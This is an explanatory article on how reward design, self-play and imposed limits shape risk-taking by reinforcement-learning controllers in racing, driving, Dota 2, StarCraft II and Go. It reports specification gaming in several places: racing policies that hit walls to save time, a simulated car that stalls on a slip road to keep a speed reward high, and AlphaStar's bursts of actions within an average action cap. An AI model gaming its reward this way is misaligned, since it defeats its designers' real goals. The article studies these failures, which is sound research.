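# Risk-taking by reinforcement-learned controllers in games, racing, driving and robotics

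## What does it mean for a trained controller to take risks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build controllers that outplay people at Atari games, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, drive simulated racing cars faster than any recorded human, and fly real racing drones as well as world champions. They train running robots and planners for automated cars in much the same way. In most of these tasks, going faster or acting more aggressively raises the chance of a crash, a fall or a lost game. How much of this risk a controller takes depends largely on how its developers set up the training.

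### How training produces a policy

Researchers call the learned rule a policy. It maps what the controller observes to what it does, many times a second. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fuchs, Song and colleagues trained a policy for a commercial racing simulator. Its inputs included the car's speed and acceleration, the distance to the edge of the track in several directions and the curvature of the road ahead. Its outputs were a steering angle and a single signal ranging from full braking to full throttle.

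The reward is the number the policy receives at each step during training. Fuchs and colleagues rewarded the distance the car had gained along the track's centre line since the previous step. Lap time would make a poor reward because it is available only once a lap, which makes it hard to tell which of the many actions helped.

Training aims at expected return, which is the total reward of a run, averaged over many runs. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from a given moment is

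r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If, for illustration, a controller makes ten decisions a second and γ = 0.98, a reward one second away keeps about 82% of its weight, and a reward five seconds away about 36%. This can reduce caution, because the metres gained by braking late count at once, while hitting the wall comes later and is discounted. Fuchs and colleagues observe that this short-term bias weakened the incentive to brake in the racing simulator.

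Most of the trial and error takes place in simulation, because an untrained controller crashes constantly. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained the policy of their racing drone, Swift, on 100 million simulated interactions, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Fuchs and colleagues' simulated cars drove about 946,000 km on average before they beat the fastest human lap. A simulated crash damages no hardware, and the designers' reward function sets the policy's penalty for it, which may be zero.

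Where there is an opponent, developers often use self-play, in which a policy trains against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI's system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI included older versions because a policy that plays only its immediate predecessor can forget how to beat other opponents. Roboticists face the same problem, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a refinement that draws opponents from a pool of past policies and favours the harder ones. The choice of opponents matters for risk-taking because whether a gamble succeeds depends on the opponent.

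### The price of a crash

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that choosing a policy by its expected return is a case of maximising expected utility. Only the average return matters, so a certain reward of 5 is worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 10, and a 3% chance of a wreck counts for 3% of the value the designers assigned to a wreck. This is the default, but designers can instead choose a risk-averse objective that gives bad runs extra weight.

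A crash can lower that average in two ways. The designers may subtract a penalty, and they may also end the run, as Swift's designers did, so that the policy loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. That loss shrinks as the run goes on. A policy that earns 1 per second on a 60-second course loses 50 by crashing after 10 seconds but only 5 by crashing after 55, so it has less to lose by taking a risk near the end. If the designers instead subtract 1 for every second on the course, crashing early avoids later subtractions, and the penalty must exceed the amount avoided for a crash to lower the total.

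It took Fuchs and colleagues some effort to find a penalty for wall contact that worked. With no penalty, their policies did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls. With a fixed penalty, the car either carried on as before or stood still with the brakes fully on, depending on the penalty's size. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed during contact solved the problem. Later Gran Turismo agents kept a penalty of this general kind. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that without it the policy would learn to save time by hitting the wall. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) penalises both wall contact and cutting corners.

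It is possible to calculate how many crashes a given reward tolerates. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They then looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

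G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose that staying parked returns 0, a completed trip 1 and a trip with a crash −C. The equation then reduces to p/(1 − p) = C, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car completes more than C trips per crash. With C at 10, driving breaks even at one crash per ten completed trips. A designer who would accept one crash per 100,000 completed trips has to set C at 100,000.

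Knox and colleagues compared the return from a trip with a crash to the return from staying parked for nine published automated-driving reward functions. Seven gave the trip with the crash a higher return. Even the strictest of the nine would have given driving a higher expected return than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by their rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where, as they note, road standards do not apply. These calculations also describe the reward functions rather than the behavior of trained policies. A policy trained on a lenient reward may still drive carefully if crashing never happens to increase its return.

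### A race at three speeds

An invented race shows how these quantities combine. A controller can fly a course at one of three speeds, each with its own chance of a crash. Its opponent finishes in 17 seconds 50% of the time and in 19 seconds 30% of the time, and crashes the other 20% of the time.

| Speed | Finishing time | Chance of a crash | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if the opponent has already crashed |
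|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 s | 2% | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 18 s | 10% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Fast | 16.5 s | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The slow speed wins only when the opponent crashes and the controller does not, which gives 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196. The medium speed also beats the 19-second opponent, which gives 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The fast speed wins whenever the controller does not crash, which gives 0.70. If a win is worth 1 and every other outcome 0, the best policy is to fly fast and crash in three races out of ten, so those crashes do not mean that training has failed.

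If each crash carries a penalty C, the slow, medium and fast speeds are worth 0.196 − 0.02C, 0.45 − 0.10C and 0.70 − 0.30C, respectively. Fast is best while C is below 1.25, medium is best between 1.25 and about 3.2, and slow is best above that. The best speed changes only because the penalty does, since the controller's skill and the opponent stay the same.

The objective matters as much. If the reward is for completing the course, whoever wins, slow is the best choice whatever the penalty for crashing. The best choice can also change if the designers keep the reward for winning but the opponent improves, as it would in self-play. Against an opponent that always finishes in 17 seconds, the slow and medium speeds never win, and fast stays best until C reaches 2.5.

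The risks a policy takes also depend on what it can observe. Once the opponent has crashed, flying slowly is best, with a 0.98 chance of winning against 0.70 for flying fast, but a policy can use this only if it can observe the crash. A policy that knew in advance which of the three things the opponent would do would fly fast against the 17-second run, medium against the 19-second run and slow after a crash. Even with no penalty for crashing, it would win about 82% of its races instead of 70% and crash in about 18% instead of 30%. Swift's policy received no information about its opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues remark that it potentially risked too much when in the lead and too little when behind, whereas human pilots could slow down to protect a clear lead.

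### Risk-taking, aggression and recklessness

Flying fast in this race is risk-taking because it accepts a higher chance of a bad outcome in exchange for better performance. Aggression means putting pressure on an opponent or another road user, which may or may not endanger the aggressor. A heavy car that nudges a light one off the track, for example, is aggressive at little risk to itself. A drone that cuts close to the gates while alone on a course is taking risks without being aggressive.

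Recklessness is harder to define because it is a judgment that depends on whose losses one counts. Flying fast after the opponent has crashed is reckless by the controller's own objective, since it lowers the chance of winning by 28 percentage points and gains nothing. Grinding along the walls in Gran Turismo was sound under a reward with no wall penalty, but it would be reckless to anyone who had to pay for the car. More information or more training may cure the first kind of recklessness, but more training on the same reward will not cure the second and could well make it worse.

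A collision penalty also does not apply to near misses in the runs where they occur. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers automated driving, finds that the usual safety terms penalize collisions but do not reward safe driving relative to the risk taken, although several publications extend the reward function to cover near collisions. Close driving still lowers the average reward across runs, because it leads to collisions in some of them, but only for the kinds of traffic that the simulator contains.

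### Learned restraint and imposed limits

A controller may hold back because its policy learned to do so in training (learned restraint) or because engineers restrict its actions from outside the policy, regardless of what it has learned (an imposed limit).

Safety can be built into a controller's training or enforced on its actions, and both approaches have an established literature. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes methods that build safety constraints into the learning process, so that each update steers the policy away from unsafe behaviour. It also describes shields, which act directly on the policy's choices. A shield placed before the policy masks the actions the policy may not choose, and a shield placed after it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*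 (2026) makes much the same distinction between optimising reward under safety costs and putting a verified filter between the policy and its environment. A filter that checks each proposed action while the system runs is called a safety filter.

In principle the two are easy to tell apart by removing the limit and seeing whether the behaviour changes. During evaluation, Fuchs and colleagues capped how far the steering, throttle and brake could move between frames, to match what a person can do with a physical wheel and pedals. The cap was for fairness rather than safety, and they found that it had no significant effect on lap times. The two are harder to tell apart when a shield also operates during training. The policy then never experiences the crashes that the shield prevents, and it may come to propose dangerous actions because it is never penalised for them.

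Restraint can be learned without being spontaneous. A policy that brakes for a wall because its designers penalized hitting walls has learned to hold back, but the designers supplied the reason. When explaining a controller's caution, it therefore helps to know who set the penalty for carelessness, as well as where in the system the restraint is located.

### What would show that restraint grows with skill

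A falling crash rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because better control can raise or lower the rate. In the earlier three-speed race, with a penalty of 2 for each crash, medium is the best speed and the controller crashes in 10% of races. If training halves the chance of a crash at every speed, fast becomes worth 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 and medium only 0.475 − 0.10 = 0.375. The best policy is then to drive fast, and the crash rate rises to 15%.

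Knox and colleagues note that a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled learner not to move at all, and that the penalty needed to discourage collisions generally rises as the driving improves. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. If crashes fell under such a schedule, the increasing penalty might explain the drop as well as the improving skill.

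An opposing effect could make controllers more cautious as they improve, even if the reward function stays the same. When a crash ends the run, a policy that earns a reward of 2 per second forfeits twice as much by crashing as one that earns 1. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is stronger.

An experiment would have to hold the reward fixed while capability rises. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for a related problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies of very different sizes on each, and scored the results against the designers' actual goal. The true score dropped as capability rose in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the behaviour also changed suddenly. In one, the designers wanted short journeys on a motorway with a slip road but rewarded high average speed. Small policies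 merged their car into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck. A car that never merges can't crash while merging, so a crash count alone would have made this failure look like caution. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the reward was for surviving while shooting little, larger policies mostly manoeuvred better, shot less and also scored more. The study did not measure crashes, but the same design can be used to study risk.

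Applying this design to risk means measuring crash rates as performance rises, with the same opponents and the same imposed limits. It also means measuring safety margins, because crash counts are often too small to support firm conclusions. For example, twenty runs without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of nearly 14%. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded one such margin, the distance between the drone and the nearest part of the gate as the drone flies through.

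A narrow margin may be no more dangerous than a wide one if control is precise. In a standard classroom exercise, a program crosses a grid beside a cliff, loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and makes a random move one time in ten. A learning method that accounts for its own random moves settles on a longer path, away from the edge. The wide margin allows for those moves, and as they are phased out, the best path shifts to the edge. Convincing evidence that a policy has become faster without taking more risk would be that it gains speed on an unchanged reward, crashes less, and keeps a margin that does not shrink relative to its own errors.

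Published work seldom allows such a clean test. Knox and colleagues had first-hand accounts of how the reward was chosen for eight of the driving papers they examined. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably.

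## Did game-playing agents become more aggressive as they became stronger?

OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, both reached the level of leading human players in 2019. Their developers described some of how the agents' play changed during training. Both agents gave up their riskiest strategies as they improved, but OpenAI Five kept attacking in situations where people tend to be cautious. It is not obvious whether this was risk-taking or better execution.

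### What OpenAI Five gained and lost by fighting

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five players. Each player controls a hero, collects gold and experience to make it stronger, and helps attack the enemy's base. A hero that dies comes back after a delay, so death is less final than a crash that ends a training run. But the player loses time, and the other team gains gold and experience.

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 policy from random play, without human games to imitate, between June 2018 and April 2019. The reward function in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave every hero 5 for a win and 2.25 when one of the enemy's outermost towers was destroyed. A hero that died lost 1. Losing health also reduced the reward, and the reduction was larger when the hero had less health left. Under the formula, a hero that fell from full health to 90% lost 0.10, while one that fell from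 10% to zero lost 0.44.

Other parts of the reward made fighting more attractive. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so a team's total from deaths was enemy deaths minus its own, and trading one hero for one enemy hero left that total unchanged. The reward for destroying a tower was also much larger than the penalty for a death. Summed over the five heroes, an outermost tower added 11.25, whereas a death subtracted 1, plus amounts for the lost health and for any gold and experience the killers collected.

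OpenAI shrank all rewards except the one for winning by 40% every ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow so powerful that the end of the game would otherwise have dominated the training. Destroying the same tower therefore earned each hero a reward of 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.81 after twenty, which gave the policy some reason to attack early.

The way a team shared the cost of a death also changed during training. Each hero's final reward r mixed its own reward ρ with the team's average ρ̄:

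r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". With τ at 0.3, a hero that died bore 0.76 of the penalty itself. OpenAI gradually raised τ to 1, which split the penalty equally among the five heroes, at 0.2 each. The team's total penalty did not change, but a hero no longer had an individual incentive to avoid a sacrifice that helped the others.

### AlphaStar's human starting point and its league

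In StarCraft II, two players each build an economy and an army, and a player who loses all their buildings is defeated. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a much sparser reward than OpenAI's: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay. It lists no penalty for losing units, so an army mattered only for what it added to the chance of winning.

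DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. Before any reinforcement learning, it already ranked above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for departing from the imitation policy, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. Some of its restraint in choosing fights probably came from human play, although nobody has measured how much.

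The final version then trained for 44 days in a league, a growing population of current and past agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained to beat every opponent in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. In half of its games, a main agent faced past members of the league, drawn with a weight of

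(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the draw favours difficult ones. If p is 2, for illustration, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one that it beats 90% of the time.

This should make gambles less effective, because an agent whose surprise attack beats most opponents but fails against a few well-prepared ones will face those few repeatedly.

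### Early pressure, sacrifices and match results

By June 2018, when it was beating amateur teams, OpenAI Five already played a fast, attacking game. OpenAI (2018) described how the system's heroes ambushed opponents who had moved too far forward, and gathered to take towers before the other side could organise a response. They also repeatedly gave up their own "safe lane", the side of the map that is easier for a team to defend, in order to control the enemy's.

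Professional teams had adopted the same exchange in the preceding few years, and it had become the prevailing tactic, although giving up territory like this might look reckless. Blitz, a professional Dota commentator, said he had learned it only after eight years of play. The early pressure worked against weaker opponents. OpenAI reported that a team of audience volunteers lost within 14 minutes at a public event in August 2018, whereas an even game takes about 45 minutes.

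Dota players can also pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called a buyback. Until December 2018, hand-written rules decided when OpenAI Five did this, so even frequent buybacks in its matches that summer don't show whether the policy had learned to favor constant fighting.

When OpenAI first gave the policy control of buybacks, it used them worse than the old rules had. The policy then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buybacks, and its overall skill dropped. OpenAI solved this by giving the policy control gradually. The final agent spent its resources more freely than people, who tend to save consumable items and slow-recharging abilities for a better opportunity.

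OpenAI Five's results against strong teams changed sharply after August 2018:

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length of wins (minutes) | Length of losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 39, 49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming, Chinese Legends | 0–2 | none | 46, 52 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32, 48, 49 | none |
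| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 26, 28 | none |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 28, 32 | none |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | 21, 38 | none |

OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* attributed the two defeats in late August to too little training, bugs and the remaining hand-written rules. OpenAI reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version. Over four days in April 2019, it also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned.

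*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of the system, reports that it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move its view around the map as people do. The final version played anonymously online under a cap on its rate of actions and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

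### Did their style change during training?

Early in its training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over building up resources for later, a style its developers call risky. If it gained an early advantage, it won in under 20 minutes, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights and pressed hard when well ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources.

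This account rests on comments from human players, and the developers warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously. Match lengths are at least consistent with it. OpenAI Five's three wins in August 2018 each took less than 25 minutes, and its five losses each took more than 35. From October onwards it won all 12 games, including three that lasted more than 38 minutes, so by then it could also win long games. The comparison is rough because the opponents and the game's rules changed between events and some losing teams surrendered early.

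It is also unclear whether skill caused the change, because OpenAI altered the objective during the same period. Besides raising team spirit, it lengthened the policy's time horizon for future rewards from 60 seconds to 840. A reward five minutes away keeps less than 1% of its value at the shorter horizon and about 70% at the longer one. The longer horizon makes building up resources more worthwhile, so it alone might have made early fights less attractive.

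OpenAI also tried to change the style directly. At one stage the heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who approached, which brought more reward in the short run but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. So OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random in training games and penalised them for straying. A later test suggested this may not have been necessary.

Some of the restraint the agents learned came from their early weakness and was unhelpful. Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that stays in one place and attacks only those who challenge it. Untrained heroes lost to it, learned never to approach it, and would still have kept away once they were strong enough to win. To remove this restraint, OpenAI varied Roshan's health from game to game so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

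Agents could also fail to learn how to handle a gamble. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, on the final version of the game, and found that its skill fell as it began to use the item. The developers suspected that the large swings in reward made outcomes too hard to predict. After they banned purchases of the item, Rerun kept improving and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun would be a cleaner case for studying playing style because the game stayed the same throughout its training, but its developers reported its strength and its predictions of who would win, not how often it attacked.

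The evidence for AlphaStar is more limited. DeepMind reported in its January announcement that early agents in the league favoured "cheesy" strategies, very quick rushes with particular units, but that these risky strategies disappeared as training progressed. Later agents built up their economies with extra workers, or sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. The sacrifice was aggressive, but it was more of a trade than a gamble, since the agent gave up two units in exchange for damage to the opponent's economy.

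League training is a plausible explanation for the change, because a rush is much less useful once the other agents can defend against it. Vinyals and colleagues found that the main agents in the later league improved against a separate set of test opponents, whose strategies included an early rush. The exploiters also became less successful against the main agents over time.

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar online after imitation alone, after 27 days in the league and after 44 days. They published ratings for each stage and, for the league, tracked which units the agents built. These measures do not show how often or how early the agents attacked, or how many attacks failed. DeepMind released the recordings of all the online games, so other researchers could still count the attacks.

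### Was a bold attack a risky one?

Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health. OpenAI Five would still attack with such a hero, even though its reward penalised damage most heavily at low health. To its developers, it seemed to have a "very finely-tuned understanding" of when the attack was worth the risk.

The risk of such an attack depends partly on who carries it out. Suppose a team has a 55% chance of winning the game if it retreats, an 80% chance if it attacks successfully, and a 30% chance if its attack fails. Players who succeed in 40% of such attacks would win 50% of their games by attacking, so they should retreat. An agent that succeeds in 80% of them would win 70%, so it should attack. The agent would look much bolder even if both were equally determined not to lose.

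The same example shows that risk-taking depends on what counts as the bad outcome. Attacking raises the agent's chance of losing a hero but lowers its chance of losing the game. When only winning matters and draws are rare, the policy most likely to win is also the least likely to lose. An agent can then improve by risking heroes, units or territory, but not by accepting a higher chance of defeat. AlphaStar's win-or-lose reward comes close to this case, but OpenAI Five was also rewarded for towers, gold and survival.

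AlphaStar's early matches provide direct evidence of superior execution. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found that in each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more over five seconds of combat, with no wasted commands. He found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, excluding redundant commands and those unrelated to the fight. As he notes, better control of individual units often lets an outnumbered army win, so AlphaStar could have good odds in a fight that would be risky for a person. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* includes the judgment that trying to beat OpenAI Five "mechanically" was "not possible".

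Good judgment may have mattered as well as quick control. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October follow-up to the January post, TLO said the later system "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent". TLO had by then joined the project and co-written its paper, so his assessment was not independent. In the same post, MaNa said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

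Some dangerous moves, however, were not calculated risks. For a time, OpenAI Five received no information about areas where an enemy ability was dropping projectiles. Its heroes learned to walk out of such an area once their health began to fall, but not to avoid entering it. Spectators could see the area on the screen, so they might have mistaken this behaviour for boldness.

Distinguishing precision from risk-taking requires knowing how often attacks failed at each stage of training and what the agent could have expected from retreating. Better execution is enough to explain more frequent attacks if a smaller share of them fail. If a larger share fail and the agent still wins more games, it has begun to take bigger risks with its heroes or units. The published accounts do not include these failure counts.

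### Playing safe when ahead in Go

Programs for the board game Go became known for playing safely when ahead and making desperate moves when behind, the opposite of OpenAI Five's pattern. The player with more points wins in Go, whatever the margin, so a program that maximises its chance of winning ignores the margin.

Suppose such a program is ahead and can choose between a quiet move, which wins by about 2 points 98% of the time, and an ambitious one, which wins by about 20 points 90% of the time. It will choose the quiet move, even though the ambitious one would score far more on average. Now suppose it is behind and can choose between a solid move, which almost always loses by 2 points, and a trick, which wins 5% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. It will try the trick, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one.

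AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, gave away points late in games it was winning. In the game it lost, it fell behind after Lee's unexpected 78th move and then played several moves that threatened little and made its position worse. A program that assumes strong replies can estimate nearly the same tiny chance of winning for every move, so its choice may look arbitrary.

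OpenAI Five pressed when it was well ahead and avoided fights when it was behind. Differences between the games probably explain part of this. An advantage in Dota tends to grow, because gold and experience make heroes stronger, so pressing can be the safest way to protect a lead. A team that is behind can also gather resources and fight later, when its chances are better. In Go, the board fills up, so a player who is behind has fewer chances to recover with every move. The rewards also differed, because OpenAI Five still earned some reward for towers and gold when a game was nearly won or lost.

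Go programmers later changed this behaviour by changing the objective. KataGo, released by David Wu in 2019, still aims mainly to win but also gives some weight to the margin. Wu added this partly to make the program more useful in handicap games, in which the stronger player starts far behind. If the program is rewarded only for winning, nearly every move in such a position can look equally hopeless. Counting the margin makes losing by 2 points better than losing by 20, which favours solid moves while the program waits for its opponent to make mistakes.

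## Why did developers limit how fast game agents could act?

DeepMind and OpenAI slowed their game agents down mainly to make the comparison with people fairer. A program connected directly to a game can give commands far faster than a person with a mouse and keyboard. Vinyals and colleagues recount that the most successful StarCraft programs before AlphaStar relied on abilities such as issuing tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewing the whole map at once, and still lost to strong amateurs.

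David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, argued in his 2020 University of Waterloo master's thesis that chess without a clock becomes a much simpler brute-force search, and that chess with a microsecond per move mostly tests how efficient the program's code is. StarCraft's designers made it for human hands, so an agent without human limits is in effect playing a different game.

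### Where the limits sat

Developers can limit how often an agent acts, how soon it responds to an event and how much of the game it sees at once. DeepMind changed AlphaStar's limits between the version that beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in December 2018 and the final version described in *Nature*.

| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, final version | OpenAI Five, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
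| View | Whole map, except what the game hides from the player | One screen at a time, plus an overview map | Everything visible to its team |
| Action rate | At most 50 in 5 s and 300 in a minute | At most 22 in 5 s | One every 133 ms |
| Delay | About 350 ms on average | About 110 ms, plus a wait chosen by the policy | About 200 ms |
| Game | One race, one map | Three races, four maps | 17 of more than 100 heroes, some items removed |

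A monitoring layer outside AlphaStar's policy enforced the action cap by passing commands on to the game and blocking any over the limit. The camera limit was part of the interface. For enemy units outside the current screen, the final version received little more than their position and owner, and it could place buildings only within the screen. This did not fully match human play, because AlphaStar could still select its own units anywhere on the map.

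AlphaStar's developers imposed only part of its delay. Computation and the network took about 110 milliseconds. With each action, the policy also chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, during which the agent could not react to a surprise.

OpenAI Five acted on a more rigid schedule. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI let the policy choose an action on every fourth frame, or at most 450 times a minute. In July 2018, OpenAI raised the agent's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to a person's, and reported no evidence that its play changed. The longer delay made the agent act on older information but did not reduce the number of actions.

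OpenAI restricted the game's rules for a different reason. It left out items that let a player control several units at once because supporting them would have complicated the system. Vinyals and colleagues cite these simplifications, and the lack of a camera limit, as differences from AlphaStar.

### What an average hides

The final AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. StarCraft's own counter counts actions differently. DeepMind explained in its October 2019 post that one agent action combines selecting units, choosing what they do and choosing a target, which the counter may record as up to three actions. The cap could therefore appear in the game as as many as 792 actions a minute. Camera movements also counted toward the cap, although the game's counter ignores them.

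A cap of 22 actions per five seconds still allows bursts. An agent could take all 22 in one second, a rate of 1,320 a minute, and none in the next four. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that there were also limits over longer periods, to keep the average rate reasonable.

The December 2018 version had a looser cap of the same kind. After the January announcement, Vinyals told players that the cap allowed 600 actions a minute over five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over a full minute. The agent could therefore take 50 actions in five seconds of fighting if it did less before or afterwards.

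Such a burst barely affects a whole-game average. Suppose an agent takes 1,800 actions in a ten-minute game, an average of 180 a minute. If it moves some of them from quiet periods into one fight and takes 50 actions in five seconds, its average is still 180 a minute, but during the fight it acts at more than three times that rate.

DeepMind's January post described AlphaStar as significantly slower than the professionals, based on averages of about 280 actions a minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Korzekwa examined the second game against MaNa and found that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and that its five-second peak was also lower, at 495 to MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably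 decided the match.

### Did the first AlphaStar win by speed?

DeepMind argued in its January post that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the whole map. Aleksi Pietikäinen disputed this in an essay summarised in the forum post *[Link] Did AlphaStar just click faster?*. According to the summary, AlphaStar sustained more than 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time and exceeded 1,500 for fractions of a second. The fastest human players cannot stay above 500 for more than a second or two.

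Pietikäinen suspected that DeepMind had raised the cap to allow for useless clicks. People often repeat a command several times to no effect, and an agent trained to imitate them would copy the habit. A higher cap would keep these clicks from using up the agent's allowance, but it would also leave room for superhuman bursts of useful ones. A reply to the forum post objected that useless clicks give no advantage, so a high count could make AlphaStar look faster than it effectively was.

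In a note added to its post on 29 January, DeepMind acknowledged that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Vinyals also pointed out that the game counts some commands more than once, which may explain why observers saw rates above 1,000 despite a cap of 600.

Korzekwa found no useless clicks in AlphaStar's bursts during combat, which largely answers the objection about them. In 15 games between professionals, the players' combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and one winner's highest measured peak was 215. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat 14 times. Korzekwa concluded that this speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, though he judged by eye which moments counted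 as combat. MaNa also attributed AlphaStar's wins to its mechanics, because the games had few crucial decisions.

The evidence supports the critics' claim that speed mattered, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar would have lost without it, because nobody repeated the matches with the same agents under a tighter cap. Capping the number of actions also doesn't limit their accuracy. One commenter on the forum post argued that in most fights AlphaStar clicked about as often as its opponent, but more precisely.

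The final version, playing Protoss as its predecessor had in the December matches, reached an online rating of 6,275 under the tighter limits. That was close to the 6,334 that Vinyals and colleagues calculated for the professional player TLO from his recent games. The earlier version had beaten TLO 5–0, although he was not playing his usual race. The comparison is indirect, and the tighter limits cannot explain the whole difference between the two results, because the final version also had to handle more maps and opposing races.

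### The live game against MaNa

MaNa played AlphaStar again on 24 January 2019, during DeepMind's live broadcast of the announcement. This time he faced a prototype that had to move a camera around the map. He repeatedly flew a transport carrying a few powerful ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar pulled its whole army back to defend, and the transport left before the army could catch it. AlphaStar had been ahead, but the distraction gave MaNa time to build a stronger army, and he won.

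Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that the AI lost as soon as it was missing one of its superhuman advantages. But the prototype had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa found that agents with about the prototype's amount of training lost 94% of their training games against the agents that had beaten MaNa. He suspected that the camera and the short training both contributed. The prototype seemed less likely to split its forces, as expected if it could no longer watch two distant places at once. The earlier agents might have had the same weakness, which MaNa needed several games to find.

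DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with the version that saw the whole map. DeepMind treated this as evidence that neither speed nor the wider view had decided the December games. The ratings are relevant to the effect of the wider view, but they are weak evidence about speed because DeepMind did not report a tighter action cap for the camera version.

### What the limits cost

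Vinyals and colleagues used ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same, to measure how the limits affected performance. They trained agents with no action cap and with caps ranging from zero to twice the final one. To save computation, these agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map and trained for less time than the full system.

Lower caps made the agents significantly weaker. Vinyals has also said that early agents trained with very low caps did not try to control individual units in fights. Surprisingly, raising the cap also made agents weaker. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting their control of units instead of exploring a range of strategies. If so, longer training might remove the disadvantage, but the experiment did not test this.

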